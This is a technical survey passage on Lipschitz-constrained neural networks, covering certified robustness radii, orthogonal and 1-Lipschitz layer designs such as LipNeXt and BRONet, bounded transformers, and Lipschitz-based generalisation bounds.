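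Many harmless changes lie far outside the certified ball. For example, a 32-by-32 image might have a black left half and a white right half. Shifting the edge between them by one pixel changes 96 values by 1 each, a Euclidean distance of √96 ≈ 9.8, which is about 69 times the common radius of 36/255. A person would hardly notice the difference, but the certificate does not guarantee that the prediction stays the same. Small rotations and changes in lighting can also move an image far outside the ball.

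The certified ball can also be too large. Suppose a model has to flag body temperatures above 38.0 °C, and its prediction at 37.9 °C has a certified radius of 0.2 °C. The model gives the same answer at 37.9 °C and 38.05 °C, so one of the answers must be wrong.

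## Building networks whose bound is known in advance

A certified radius is large only if the margin is large compared with the Lipschitz bound, and ordinary training does not optimize for this. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 image. A standard 56-layer residual network has a margin of 10.2, but changing the image by a Euclidean distance of about 0.07 can reduce it to 0. A 1-Lipschitz network, built so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1, has a certified radius of about 0.24.

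The usual way to build such a network is to give every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that the product bound is also at most 1. The designer must also keep the network's true constant from falling far below 1, because a network whose output changes too little with its input cannot produce large margins.

### Why orthogonal layers help

A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I. All its singular values are 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the product bound is exact for a chain of them, without the looseness that misaligned directions cause.

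Dividing a matrix by its spectral norm also gives a constant of 1, but it leaves the other singular values below 1. Suppose ten 2-by-2 layers each have singular values 1 and 0.5, with a random rotation between consecutive layers. Each layer multiplies the average squared length of a vector by (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. After ten layers the root-mean-square length is about 0.095 of the original, but the product bound is still 1.

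Layers that change the number of coordinates use semi-orthogonal matrices, whose rows or columns are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. A semi-orthogonal matrix with more outputs than inputs preserves the length of every vector. One with fewer outputs than inputs must send some directions to zero, but it preserves the length of vectors perpendicular to those directions.

### Penalising departures from orthogonality

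*Parseval Networks* adds a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm and β sets the strength. With β and the learning rate both equal to 1/2, a gradient step on the penalty alone replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). This changes each singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. Brau and colleagues point out that the step is identical to the simplest version of Björck and Bowie's 1971 algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix.

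Training has to balance the penalty against the classification loss, and running the algorithm to convergence after every update would take too long. The matrices are therefore only approximately orthogonal, and a valid certificate must use their actual norms instead of an assumed value of 1.

LiResNet, a convolutional network from 2023, is trained with a direct penalty on the product bound. Its residual blocks are linear, so the norm of the single matrix I + W bounds the Lipschitz constant of x + Wx. This bound can be much tighter than the one from the sum rule. If W = −0.5I, the sum rule gives 1.5, but the block's constant is 0.5. The norms are estimated with power iteration, which can underestimate them, so a certificate needs an allowance for that error.

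### Building the constraint into the weights

A parameterisation lets the optimiser change an unrestricted matrix θ and converts θ into a weight matrix W that always satisfies the constraint. The Cayley transform does this in two steps:

1. Form A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A.
2. Set W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Since Aᵀ = −A, the transpose of W is (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). All these factors commute, so WᵀW = I. The matrix I + A is always invertible because a real skew-symmetric matrix has only imaginary eigenvalues, so −1 cannot be an eigenvalue of A.

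For a 2-by-2 example, let θ have rows (3, 2) and (1.5, −7). The diagonal entries cancel, and A has rows (0, a) and (−a, 0), with a = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Multiplying out the formula gives W the rows

(1 − a², −2a)/(1 + a²) and (2a, 1 − a²)/(1 + a²),

which are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). This is a rotation by 2·arctan(a), or about 53 degrees. Any change to θ gives another rotation, so ordinary gradient descent works without modification.

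The transform misses all orthogonal matrices that have −1 as an eigenvalue, as Luo and colleagues note. In two dimensions, it never gives a reflection, and it approaches a half turn only as *a* goes to infinity.

For a convolution with circular padding, the program applies the transform to the small matrix at each frequency. It can store the resulting matrices after training, but every layer still needs a Fourier transform and its inverse each time the network runs. BRONet (Lai and co-authors, 2025) also works in the frequency domain, using W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, where θ has fewer columns than rows. W reverses vectors in the span of θ's columns and leaves vectors perpendicular to that span unchanged.

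**Almost-orthogonal layers** avoid matrix inverses by rescaling the columns of θ. Let D be the diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ, and set W = θD^(−1/2). Each diagonal entry of D − θᵀθ is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The matrix therefore has no negative eigenvalues, which means that W never lengthens a vector.

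If θ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), then θᵀθ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and D = diag(2, 3). The singular values of W are 1 and about 0.41, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz but far from orthogonal. If the columns of θ are perpendicular, W is orthogonal. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (*LipNeXt*, 2026) write that training brings layers built this way close to orthogonality.

**Residual layers.** A convex potential layer, or CPL, computes

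x − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀReLU(θx + b).

The sum rule would give a bound of 1 + 2 = 3, but the slope restriction shows that the constant is at most 1. If the input changes by d, let u = θd be the change in the neurons' inputs and v the change in their outputs. The squared length of the output change is

‖d‖² − (4/‖θ‖²) · vᵀu + (4/‖θ‖⁴) · ‖θᵀv‖².

The last term is at most (4/‖θ‖²) · ‖v‖². Since each ReLU slope lies between 0 and 1, vᵀu is at least ‖v‖², so the last two terms sum to at most zero. In one dimension with θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|, which has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0.

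SLL generalises this layer by replacing ‖θ‖² with a diagonal matrix like the one in almost-orthogonal layers. Sandwich layers parameterise the weights that satisfy LipSDP's semidefinite condition, so they can be trained without a semidefinite solver.

### Optimising on the set of orthogonal matrices

Another approach starts with orthogonal weights and changes the optimiser so that they stay orthogonal. If G is the ordinary gradient of the loss at W, one update works as follows:

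1. Compute S = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW). It is skew-symmetric and keeps the part of the gradient that does not disturb orthogonality.
2. Replace W with W·exp(−ηS), where η is the learning rate and exp is the matrix exponential. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so the new W is orthogonal too.

Suppose W = I, η = 0.1 and G has rows (2, 3) and (1, 4). Then S has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the update rotates W by 0.1 radians. An ordinary gradient step would give rows (0.8, −0.3) and (−0.1, 0.6), which are neither perpendicular nor of length 1.

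The matrix exponential is slow to compute for large matrices, so LipNeXt replaces it with the first few terms of its power series. This approximation is accurate because each update is small. If A, the matrix in the exponent, has Frobenius norm below 0.05, the program uses I + A + ½A². For a 2-by-2 matrix at that limit, the approximation stretches vectors by about 2 parts in 10 million. Ten thousand such updates could add up to an error of 0.2%. To correct this, after each epoch (one pass through the training data) the program computes a singular value decomposition and resets every singular value to 1.

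LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of its Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. A LipNeXt network with 32 blocks multiplies by 96 orthogonal matrices. If rounding made each matrix's norm 0.1% too large, the product bound would be about 1.10, and a certificate that assumed a bound of 1 would overstate every radius by 10%.

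### Activations that preserve length

ReLU discards negative values, so even between orthogonal layers it weakens the network's response. For example, a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This function has Lipschitz constant 1, but the network's two weight matrices each have norm √2. Scaling both to norm 1 gives |x|/2. No feedforward ReLU network without residual connections can represent |x| if every weight matrix has norm at most 1.

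MinMax, also called MaxMin, avoids the loss by sorting pairs of values. It replaces (a, b) with (max(a, b), min(a, b)), which keeps both values. For example, a first layer that outputs (x/√2, −x/√2) has norm 1, and MinMax turns its output into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). A second layer that subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2 also has norm 1, and it outputs exactly |x|.

LipNeXt uses a simpler activation called β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. MinMax is a special case up to rotation, because sorting a pair (a, b) preserves the sum a + b and replaces the difference a − b with |a − b|.

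Brau and colleagues review what these networks can represent. Anil and co-authors proved that networks with GroupSort, which sorts values in groups of any fixed size, can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function, though their proof uses the ℓ∞ norm. Murari and co-authors proved a similar result for ReLU networks with 1-Lipschitz residual layers. ReLU's limitation therefore applies to plain chains of layers, and residual layers such as CPL and SLL can avoid it.

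### Losses that reward margin

Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability softmax assigns to the correct class. An ordinary network can reduce it on correctly classified images by multiplying all its scores by 10. That also multiplies the Lipschitz constant by 10, so the certified radii do not change. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot scale up its scores this way, but it still needs a loss suited to its small scores.

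A 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of √2 × 36/255 ≈ 0.20 to certify a Euclidean radius of 36/255. With two classes, softmax turns that margin into a probability of only 0.55, so cross-entropy still rewards a larger margin on images that already have the required certificate. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.05 before softmax would raise the probability to 0.98. Training methods also subtract the required margin from the correct class's score before applying softmax, so that an image certified at exactly the target radius counts as a tie.

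GloRo, a training method by Leino and co-authors, adds an extra class whose score is the second-highest score plus the required margin. The network certifies an image at the target radius exactly when the extra class does not have the highest score. EMMA, the loss used for LiResNet and LipNeXt, adjusts the required margin separately for each competing class. BRONet's loss reduces the reward for margins that already exceed the target, which leaves more capacity for the other images.

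Capacity is limited because certified balls around images with different predictions cannot overlap. If two such images are 1 unit apart, their certified radii can sum to at most 1.

### LipNeXt and the scale of current results

Most earlier certified networks had fewer than 100 million parameters, and Hu and colleagues argue that the cost of keeping convolutions orthogonal held them back. LipNeXt, published in January 2026, contains no learned convolutions. Each block processes an image in five steps:

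1. Add a learned number to each position, the same for all channels.
2. Multiply the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift some channels by one pixel up, down, left or right, and leave the others in place. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ, which would undo step 2 exactly if there were no shift.
5. Multiply by another orthogonal matrix, add a bias and apply β-Abs.

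The shift only rearranges values, so it preserves length. Hu and colleagues justify using it with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves length only if its filter has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The theorem can fail when the filter is nearly as large as the image. On a 3-by-3 image, for example, a filter whose middle row is (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), with zeros elsewhere, also preserves length. The theorem holds for a k-by-k filter if the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high, a condition they do not state. This does not affect LipNeXt's certificates, since shifts preserve length on images of any size.

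Before classification, the network replaces each channel with the Euclidean length of its values across all positions. This operation is 1-Lipschitz because the lengths of two vectors never differ by more than the length of their difference.

The table below compares the networks on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. LiResNet++ is an improved LiResNet, and the generated images come from a diffusion model.

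| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Hu and colleagues claim that LipNeXt gains 3 percentage points over earlier work, which is its lead over BRONet trained without generated images. Its lead over BRONet trained with generated images is only 0.5 points, although LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters. LipNeXt might also improve with generated images, but the comparison does not include that case.

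At radius 1, a separately trained 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified robust accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet. Randomised smoothing reached 37% certified accuracy at this radius in 2019, but its guarantee is probabilistic. Each of its certificates took about 100,000 runs of the base network, while LipNeXt needs only one run.

Larger models have higher certified robust accuracy, though the gains are modest. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, Hu and colleagues kept the depth at 32 blocks and doubled the width twice, roughly quadrupling the size of the matrices each time. Certified accuracy rose from 22.9% to 26.2% and then to 30.0%. Extra depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 32 to 128 blocks raised certified accuracy only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

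The shifts keep training fast. On eight H100 processors, one epoch takes 17.8 minutes for the 2-billion-parameter model and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, whose Fourier transforms need complex arithmetic at high precision.

On CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images, adding data raises certified robust accuracy more than switching between these architectures does. Without generated images, certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255 is 69.8% for LiResNet, 70.6% for BRONet and 73.2% for a LipNeXt with 256 million parameters. With generated images, BRONet reaches 78.3%, the same LipNeXt 79.2%, and a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters 81.7%. Generated images also prevent larger networks from overfitting. Without them, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered certified robust accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. However, each additional image helps less as the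 training set grows. Brau and colleagues cite a finding by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified robust accuracy.

### Training with the plain product bound

Kuang and colleagues question whether specialised layers are needed. They train with the ordinary product bound and choose an activation that keeps it tight. Each neuron outputs both cos z and sin z. Their derivatives, −sin z and cos z, have squares that sum to 1, so the pair is equally sensitive to small changes in z at every value of z, and the neuron cannot go dead.

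The pair also makes biases unnecessary, because any sum of shifted sines with the same frequency equals A cos z + B sin z for some weights A and B. In the earlier example of 100 sine neurons that cancel, A and B are both 0, so the product bound falls from 100 to 0.

The training loss includes a penalty μK, where K is the product bound. Every 200 steps, the program multiplies μ by K divided by the target bound, so μ grows when K is above the target and shrinks when K is below it.

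Kuang and colleagues trained small MNIST classifiers with 100-neuron layers at ten target bounds from 10 to 100. Their method had the lowest training loss at the seven loosest bounds, and CPL had the lowest at the three tightest. The table gives the cross-entropy at three of the ten bounds.

| Target bound | CPL | Sandwich | ReLU with product bound | Sine and cosine with product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
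| 10 | 3.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.40 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.30 × 10⁻³ | 5.48 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 21.5 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.85 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 2.93 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.40 × 10⁻⁹ |

The new activation helps most when the bound is tight. At a bound of 10, its loss was one-sixth of ReLU's. At the three loosest bounds, even ReLU with the product bound had a lower loss than all four specialised methods.

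These results do not show that the method gives better certificates. Kuang and colleagues report no certified robust accuracy, and test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and bound. A lower loss at a looser bound can also come with less certified robustness. An image with a loss of 5.48 × 10⁻⁴ has a margin of at least 7.5, which certifies a radius of at least 0.53 when the bound is 10. With a loss of 8.40 × 10⁻⁹ and a bound of 100, the same calculation guarantees a radius of only 0.13. The largest radii therefore appear at the tight bounds, where CPL had the lowest loss.

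Their other task was to compress MNIST images to between 8 and 128 numbers and reconstruct them with a 1-Lipschitz network. At every size, the sine and cosine network had 12% to 24% less error than principal component analysis, the best linear method. The specialised networks at best roughly matched it. The limit of 1 applies in a norm that each network learns during training, so the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm can be above 1.

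### Why attention has no global constant

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, represent pieces of text or image as vectors called tokens. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all tokens. Standard dot-product attention computes the weights by applying softmax to products between tokens. Softmax has Lipschitz constant 1/2, but the products can change arbitrarily fast when the tokens are large.

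Two tokens that are single numbers, x₁ and x₂, are enough to show this. With all weights in the layer equal to 1, the first output is

y = x₁ + p(x₂ − x₁), where p = σ(x₁x₂ − x₁²)

and σ is the sigmoid. The derivative of p with respect to x₁ is p(1 − p)(x₂ − 2x₁). At the tokens (0, t), both products are 0, so p = 1/2 and

∂y/∂x₁ = 1/2 + t · t/4 = 1/2 + t²/4.

Dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. Two scalar tokens, x and t, are enough to show this when the queries, keys and values are the tokens themselves. The output for the first token is (1 − p)x + pt, where p is the attention weight on the second token. Near x = 0, a small change in x changes the product xt by t times as much, which changes p, and the output changes by about t times the change in p. The derivative of the output at x = 0 is therefore 1/2 + t²/4, which is 25.5 at t = 10 and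 2,500.5 at t = 100, and it grows without limit as t increases.

Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, causes a similar problem. It divides a token by the standard deviation of its entries, so when those entries are nearly equal, a tiny disturbance can change the output greatly. Software usually adds a small number such as 10⁻⁶ to the variance, which limits the amplification to about 1,000.

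### Attention with a finite constant

Dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if every token lies in a ball of radius r. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) cites a bound of this kind by Castin and co-authors, and argues that the restriction is harmless in practice because the set of possible inputs is finite. But the constant can be large. In the two-token example, the largest value of ∂y/∂x₁ with both tokens in [−r, r] is between 1/2 + r²/4 and 1 + 3r²/2, so it grows with the square of r. A deep transformer multiplies such factors across its layers.

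**Distance-based attention.** Kim and co-authors proposed replacing the product between two tokens with the negative of their squared distance. A distant token then gets almost no weight, so it has little effect on the output. In the two-token example, the derivative never exceeds about 1.3, however large the tokens are, but the general bound grows with the number of tokens.

The layer multiplies tokens by one matrix to form queries and by another to form keys, then measures the distance between them. Brau and colleagues write this distance with separate matrices and call the layer Lipschitz, but it may not be if the matrices differ. With a query weight of 1 and a key weight of −1, the tokens (s, −3s) receive equal attention and the derivative is 1/2 − 12s², whose magnitude grows without bound as s increases.

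LipsFormer, a 2023 vision transformer, compares tokens by direction instead of by dot product, scales down its residual branches, and replaces layer normalisation with a step that only subtracts the mean. Subtracting the mean is a projection, so it never lengthens a vector. Comparing directions requires dividing by a vector's length, which is unstable near zero unless the program adds a small constant to the denominator. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) notes that the official LipsFormer code sets this constant to 0 in one place, which may make a bound impossible. LipsFormer also does not limit its weight matrices during training.

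### Transformers trained under a bound

Newhouse and colleagues limit the spectral norm of every weight matrix throughout training. They use Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a spectral norm of at most the learning rate η. Combined with weight decay, which multiplies W by 1 − λη at each step, this keeps ‖W‖ at or below 1/λ. If ‖W‖ is 1/λ before a step, it is at most (1 − λη)/λ + η = 1/λ afterwards. They also developed a method that reduces the singular values that are too large and leaves the small ones almost unchanged.

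A transformer can be given a finite Lipschitz bound by modifying its residual connections and attention. Trained this way to predict the next token, a model with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare text. On text from the internet, a model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21.2%, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. These bounds measure a vector's length by the root mean square of its entries, so they are not directly comparable with Euclidean bounds, but 10²⁶⁴ is too large to be useful for certification in any norm.

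The bound is a poor guide to how that model behaves on real text. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. The model also trained stably without layer normalisation. Brau and colleagues conclude that Lipschitz transformers are currently more useful for stable training than for certification, and that none has certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

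Results on images support that judgement. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) compares certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255. CertViT, a vision transformer with distance-based attention, reaches 33.1% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on TinyImageNet, while an improved LiResNet trained with generated images reaches 78.1% and 37.0%.

Menon and colleagues report 65.2% for their network, LipShiFT, on CIFAR-10 with generated images and 28.1% on TinyImageNet without them. They call it transformer-based, but like LipNeXt it replaces attention with shifts, so these results do not show that attention can be certified. The results may also be too high, because they multiply the Lipschitz bound by 1 minus the dropout rate, the share of values that the network randomly sets to zero during training. Standard software switches dropout off at test time without shrinking the network's outputs, so the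 true constant does not fall by that factor. At a dropout rate of 10%, the adjustment would inflate each certified radius by 11%.

For text, a small Euclidean change to a token's vector usually does not correspond to any edit a writer could make. Abad Rocamora and co-authors therefore bound each layer's constant with respect to an edit distance, which counts inserted, deleted and replaced symbols. One run of their network certifies how many edits leave its prediction unchanged.

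## Lipschitz bounds in theories of generalisation

The generalisation gap of a classifier is its error rate on the whole population of inputs minus its error rate on the training set. If a network misclassifies 1% of training images and 6% of all images, the gap is 5 percentage points. A small Lipschitz constant keeps the classifier's scores from changing much between a training input and a similar new one, so it should help limit the gap, though how much depends on what else we know about the function.

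For a function fixed before the data are collected, the generalisation gap is of order 1/√n with n training examples. A trained function depends on the data, so it may fit the training set by luck. The usual remedy is uniform convergence, which bounds the largest gap over the whole class of functions that training could produce, and this bound is weaker for a richer class.

Rademacher complexity measures richness by how well the class can fit random labels. Give each training input xᵢ a random sign σᵢ, equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The complexity R is the average, over the signs, of the largest value of

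(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢf(xᵢ)

that any f in the class achieves. If the functions take values between −1 and 1, R is 1 when the class can match every pattern of signs, and close to 0 when none of its functions correlates much with a typical pattern. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every average loss on the population exceeds its training average by at most 2R + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where R is the complexity of the class of losses.

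### Counting Lipschitz functions

Consider all functions from the unit cube in d dimensions to the interval [0, 1] with Lipschitz constant at most L. We can measure the richness of this class by counting how many functions it takes to approximate every member to within ε:

1. Cut the cube into small cubes of side s = ε/(L√d). No point of a small cube is farther than s√d/2 from its centre, so f differs there from its value at the centre by at most ε/2.
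2. Round the value at each centre to the nearest multiple of ε. This adds an error of at most ε/2, so the rounded function stays within ε of f.
3. Between neighbouring centres f changes by at most Ls, which is at most ε. The rounded value can therefore go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, which leaves three options for each small cube after the first.

With (L√d/ε)^d small cubes, the logarithm of the count is at most about (L√d/ε)^d · ln 3. The exponent d is unavoidable. If we instead use cubes of side just over 4ε/L and build functions by putting either a pyramid of slope L or nothing in each cube, any two of these functions differ by more than 2ε somewhere. No single function can approximate both to within ε, so the count is at least about 2^((L/(4ε))^d).

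Dudley's entropy integral converts such counts into a bound on R. In the version that Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, use, it gives

R ≤ 4a + (12/√n) ∫ₐ¹ √(ln N(u)) du for every a > 0,

where N(u) is the number of functions needed for accuracy u. If ln N(u) grows like (L√d/u)^d and d is above 2, the best choice of a gives a bound of order L√d · n^(−1/d).

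Halving this bound takes 2^d times as much data, or about a million times as much at d = 20. The factor n^(−1/20) is about 0.50 for a million examples and 0.25 for a trillion. The rate is slow because n points spread through the cube are typically about n^(−1/d) apart, and the function can rise and fall between them without changing its values at the training examples. The relevant dimension is that of the data, since only the small cubes that contain inputs affect the bound. If the images filled a ten-dimensional surface in pixel space, halving the bound would take about 1,000 times as much data.

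For classification, von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, interpret 1/L as a margin. Let r be the smallest distance between training inputs of different classes. A score that is at least 1 on one class and at most −1 on the other has to change by 2 over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 2/r. The function

f(x) = (distance to the nearest negative example − distance to the nearest positive example) / r

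achieves this value, and its sign is the prediction of the nearest-neighbour rule. Von Luxburg and Bousquet show that the support vector machine is another special case of their Lipschitz classifier, and bound the generalisation error through the Rademacher complexity of Lipschitz classes.

Xu and Mannor linked robustness to generalisation without counting functions. Cut the space of labelled inputs into q cells, and suppose the trained model's loss at any new example differs by at most ε from its loss at every training example in the same cell. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the gap in average loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

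ε + √((2q ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n).

The square-root term accounts for the difference between each cell's share of the training set and its true probability. It grows with the number of cells, which makes the bound depend on the dimension again. Halving every side of a 20-dimensional cube gives 2²⁰ cells, and two possible labels double that to about 2.1 million. The square-root term then falls below 0.1 only with about 290 million examples. Even then, each cell is 2.2 across, so for a loss with Lipschitz constant L the guarantee is only ε = 2.2L.

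### Why a kernel norm gives a faster rate

Now let the class be a ball in an RKHS, meaning all functions with RKHS norm at most B, and suppose k(x, x) = 1 for every x. By the reproducing property, Σᵢσᵢf(xᵢ) is the inner product of f with the vector v = Σᵢσᵢφ(xᵢ), where φ is the feature map. Its largest value over the ball is B‖v‖. The average of ‖v‖² is n, because each of the n squared terms equals 1 and the cross terms have random signs that average to zero. Therefore

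R ≤ B/√n.

The input dimension does not appear, and halving the bound takes four times as much data whether d is 2 or 2,000.

The earlier norm bound shows that every function in the ball has Lipschitz constant at most B times that of the feature map. But the ball contains only a small part of the functions that satisfy this bound, because the RKHS norm grows as a function rises and falls in more places, while the Lipschitz constant depends only on where the function is steepest. Take a Gaussian kernel with γ = 1 and let B = 1, so that every function in the ball is 1-Lipschitz. Suppose 10,000 training inputs lie at least 2 apart. For any pattern of values 1 and −1 on these inputs, some 1-Lipschitz function takes those values, so the class of all 1-Lipschitz functions with values in [−1, 1] has complexity 1. The ball has complexity at most 0.01, and its radius would have to be at least 100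 for it to contain such a function for every pattern.

The dimension still affects which functions have a small norm. A function has a finite norm under a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν only if its derivatives up to order ν + d/2 are square-integrable. For the Matérn-3/2 kernel with 20 inputs, that order is 11.5. A target with a corner, such as |x₁|, has no finite norm on a region that contains the corner, and approximating it more closely requires functions with ever larger norms. Noisy labels can also lead to large norms. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) cites a finding by Belkin and co-authors that the norms in kernel bounds grow with the training set when labels are noisy. If the norm B grows like √n, where n is the number of training examples, the bound B/√n does not shrink as n increases.

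### The spectral margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved a bound for neural networks that also falls roughly as 1/√n. Their networks have weight matrices A₁, …, A_K, no biases, and activations with Lipschitz constants ρ₁, …, ρ_K that map 0 to 0. The margin of a training example here is the score of its correct class minus the highest other score, so it is negative if the network misclassifies the example. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such network and every γ > 0 satisfy

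error rate ≤ T(γ) + Õ( ‖X‖ · P · C · ln W / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ),

where Õ hides constants and logarithms, and

- P = ρ₁‖A₁‖ ⋯ ρ_K‖A_K‖
- C = ( Σᵢ (‖Aᵢ − Mᵢ‖₂,₁ / ‖Aᵢ‖)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T(γ) | Share of training examples with a margin of at most γ |
| ‖X‖ | Square root of the summed squared lengths of the inputs, or b√n if every input has length b |
| P | Product bound on the Lipschitz constant |
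| C | Correction for how far the weights are from the reference matrices Mᵢ |
| ‖·‖₂,₁ | Sum of the lengths of a matrix's rows, with one row per neuron |
| W | Largest number of inputs, neurons or outputs in any layer |

The researcher has to choose the reference matrices before seeing the data. They can be zero for an ordinary network, or the identity for a residual network whose layers start close to it.

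Scaling up the last weight matrix enlarges every margin, but it enlarges P by the same factor, so dividing P by γ prevents this scaling from improving the bound. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound that improved with larger margins without this division would be invalid. The theorem covers every rescaled version of a ReLU network, so one can take the smallest value over all of them, as with the product bound alone.

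The bound can be large even when the Lipschitz constant is 1. Suppose a network has three orthogonal 100-by-100 weight matrices, ReLU activations and reference matrices of zero. Then P = 1, but each matrix has 100 rows of length 1, so C = 3^(3/2) × 100 ≈ 520. With 60,000 inputs of length 1 and γ = 0.2, the main term is 520/(0.2 × √60,000) ≈ 10.6, ignoring constants and logarithms. This term falls below 1 only with more than 6.7 million examples. In this example, C grows in proportion to the width and to the depth to the power 3/2, even though width and depth appear explicitly in the formula only inside logarithms.

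The proof has four steps:

1. **Replace errors with a smoother loss.** The ramp loss is 0 for margins above γ, 1 for negative margins and linear in between. It is never below the 0–1 error, so a Rademacher bound on it limits the error rate.
2. **Cover each layer.** A matrix whose row lengths have a bounded sum is a weighted average of simple matrices, and an average of a few well-chosen ones comes close to it. The logarithm of the number of matrices needed for accuracy ε grows like 1/ε².
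3. **Combine the layers.** An error in one layer passes through all later layers, which multiply it by at most their Lipschitz constants. This is where P comes from. Dividing the permitted error among the layers in the best way produces the exponents 2/3 and 3/2 in C.
4. **Apply Dudley's integral.** The logarithm of the count for the whole network also grows like 1/ε², instead of 1/ε^d for the class of all Lipschitz functions. The integral therefore gives 1/√n up to a logarithm.

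Bartlett and colleagues also show that the product of norms is necessary when nothing else restricts the network. The class of ReLU networks with a norm product of at most r has Rademacher complexity of at least order ‖X‖r/n. (Their printed statement omits the division by n, although their definition of the complexity includes it.) No matching result shows that C is necessary.

### Training on true and random labels

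A network with enough parameters can fit random labels perfectly, and its test error is then no better than chance. A useful bound should be larger for such a network than for one trained on true labels. Bartlett and colleagues tested this with AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, using plain stochastic gradient descent without weight decay or normalisation layers.

During training on CIFAR-10, the product of spectral norms rose along with the gap between test and training error. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed that growth. At the end of training, the raw margins were similar for true and random labels, but when normalised by ‖X‖PC/n they were clearly smaller for random labels. MNIST had much larger normalised margins than CIFAR-10 with true labels, but slightly smaller ones with random labels. CIFAR-100, which sorts similar images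 into 100 classes, looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels.

These experiments show that the normalised margin distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones for one architecture. They do not test whether the bound is numerically small, or whether it can predict which of two networks trained on the same task will generalise better. Weight decay slightly improved test error but did not visibly change the normalised margins.

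Margins were also somewhat related to robustness. Uniform noise of scale 0.15 changed the prediction 5.86% of the time on the 100 CIFAR-10 inputs with the lowest margins, compared with 0.04% on inputs with high margins. The margin must be divided by a Lipschitz constant to give a distance to a changed label, although Bartlett and colleagues describe the margin itself as that distance. Random noise is also a much weaker test of robustness than an attack.

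### Which measures predict the gap

A bound on an error rate is called vacuous if it is above 1, because it then holds for every classifier. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) write in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* that almost all existing bounds are vacuous on current deep learning tasks. As an exception, they cite Dziugaite and Roy, who optimised a PAC-Bayesian bound until it fell below 1. Such a bound applies to a network whose weights include random noise, and extending it to the original network is difficult.

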